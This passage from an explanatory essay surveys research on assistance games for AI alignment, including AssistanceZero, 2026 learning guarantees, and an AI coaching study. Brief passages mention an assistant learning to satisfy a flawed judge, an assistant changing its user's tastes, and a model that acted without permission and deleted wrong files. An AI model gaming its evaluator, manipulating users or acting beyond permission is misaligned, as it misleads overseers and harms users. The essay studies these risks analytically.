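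This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside toy problems, though the comparison was limited. The imitation assistant learned from only nine sessions with the expert, so more data might have improved it. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, because a judge would struggle to tell whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

They also sketch how to train a language model this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and a third model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests the finished code must pass, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed. However, the assistant would be learning to satisfy the judge, and a judge with blind spots would bring back the problem of a faulty objective.

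### Two results from July 2026

AssistanceZero came with no guarantee of how close its help is to the best possible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-authored, proves such a guarantee for a simpler game. In every round, the person has a wish that the assistant cannot see. She acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both receive the same reward.

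With ten wishes and four actions for each player, there are about 268 million possible pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found a structure that makes an exhaustive search unnecessary. Each of the person's actions triggers one response by the assistant, and adding a useful response helps less when the others already cover most of her wishes. Mathematicians call functions with such diminishing returns submodular, and fast methods for maximizing them approximately already existed.

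The new algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the two players earn on average at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Their total shortfall from this level grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code in advance, it grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$. The 63 percent is also a limit. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard.

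The limit applies to the worst case, and many games may allow much better results. A more serious obstacle to using these algorithms is that the person must also follow one, which means recalculating the best plan for both players in every round. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which the robot in the 2016 game never does. The guarantee allows the person's wishes to change over time, but not in response to what the assistant does. It therefore does not cover an assistant that changes its user's tastes, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits without this condition.

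In the same month, Lazarski and Fisac published a method that demands less of the person. Their robot first models someone who ignores it and a naive robot that watches her. It then works out how a person would act if she anticipated the naive robot's response, and interprets the real person's action as if she had reasoned that way. This avoids planning over every belief the robot might later hold. They prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies for a certain class of games, in which one action is enough to reveal the person's goal. That condition is plausible when the person is choosing between two block shapes, but much less so when she makes a request like "help me plan my retirement".

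### How far the program shaped practice

By 2026 the program had produced a body of theory and a few working prototypes, but it had not changed how companies trained their main systems. Laidlaw and colleagues, who had good reason to emphasize the program's success, described RLHF and its variants as dominant in 2025 and assistance games as a poorly studied method for training assistants. A year later, Lazarski and Fisac still called RLHF the conventional approach.

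Much of the technical progress also came from Russell's circle. He co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design*, *AssistanceZero* and the 2026 algorithms, and Fisac was one of CHAI's first students. But the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning accepted work by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, so reviewers outside that circle took the work seriously.

Companies' statements about their models are weak evidence of Russell's influence. OpenAI's concern that GPT-6.1 Astra acted without permission fits his second principle, but a company could want its models to ask permission because users complain when an agent deletes the wrong files.

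The framework has spread further in robotics. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Johns Hopkins University call assistance games widely studied and start from them, but drop the assumption that the human and the machine share a reward. Someone learning to fly a racing drone wants to fly well now and will rely on the machine to do it, while a good coach wants her to fly well alone. A defender of the shared reward could reply that her real preferences include learning, though she may not act on them in the middle of a race. In a study with 33 people, the AI coach sometimes held back and let learners fail. After 40 minutes of training, lap times had fallen by an average of 27.9 percent with this coach, compared with 11.3 percent with the better of two rival coaching methods.
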